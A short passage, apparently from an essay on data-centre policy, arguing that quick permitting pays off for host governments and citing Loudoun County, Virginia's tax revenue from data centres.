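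Fast permits can still be worthwhile for a government that only wants to host data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than the next six American regions combined, and they pay enough tax to cover all of the local government's operating expenses, according to Silicon Continent. The county receives about ten dollars in tax for every dollar it spends on services for them, although the labs that use the machines are mostly in California.
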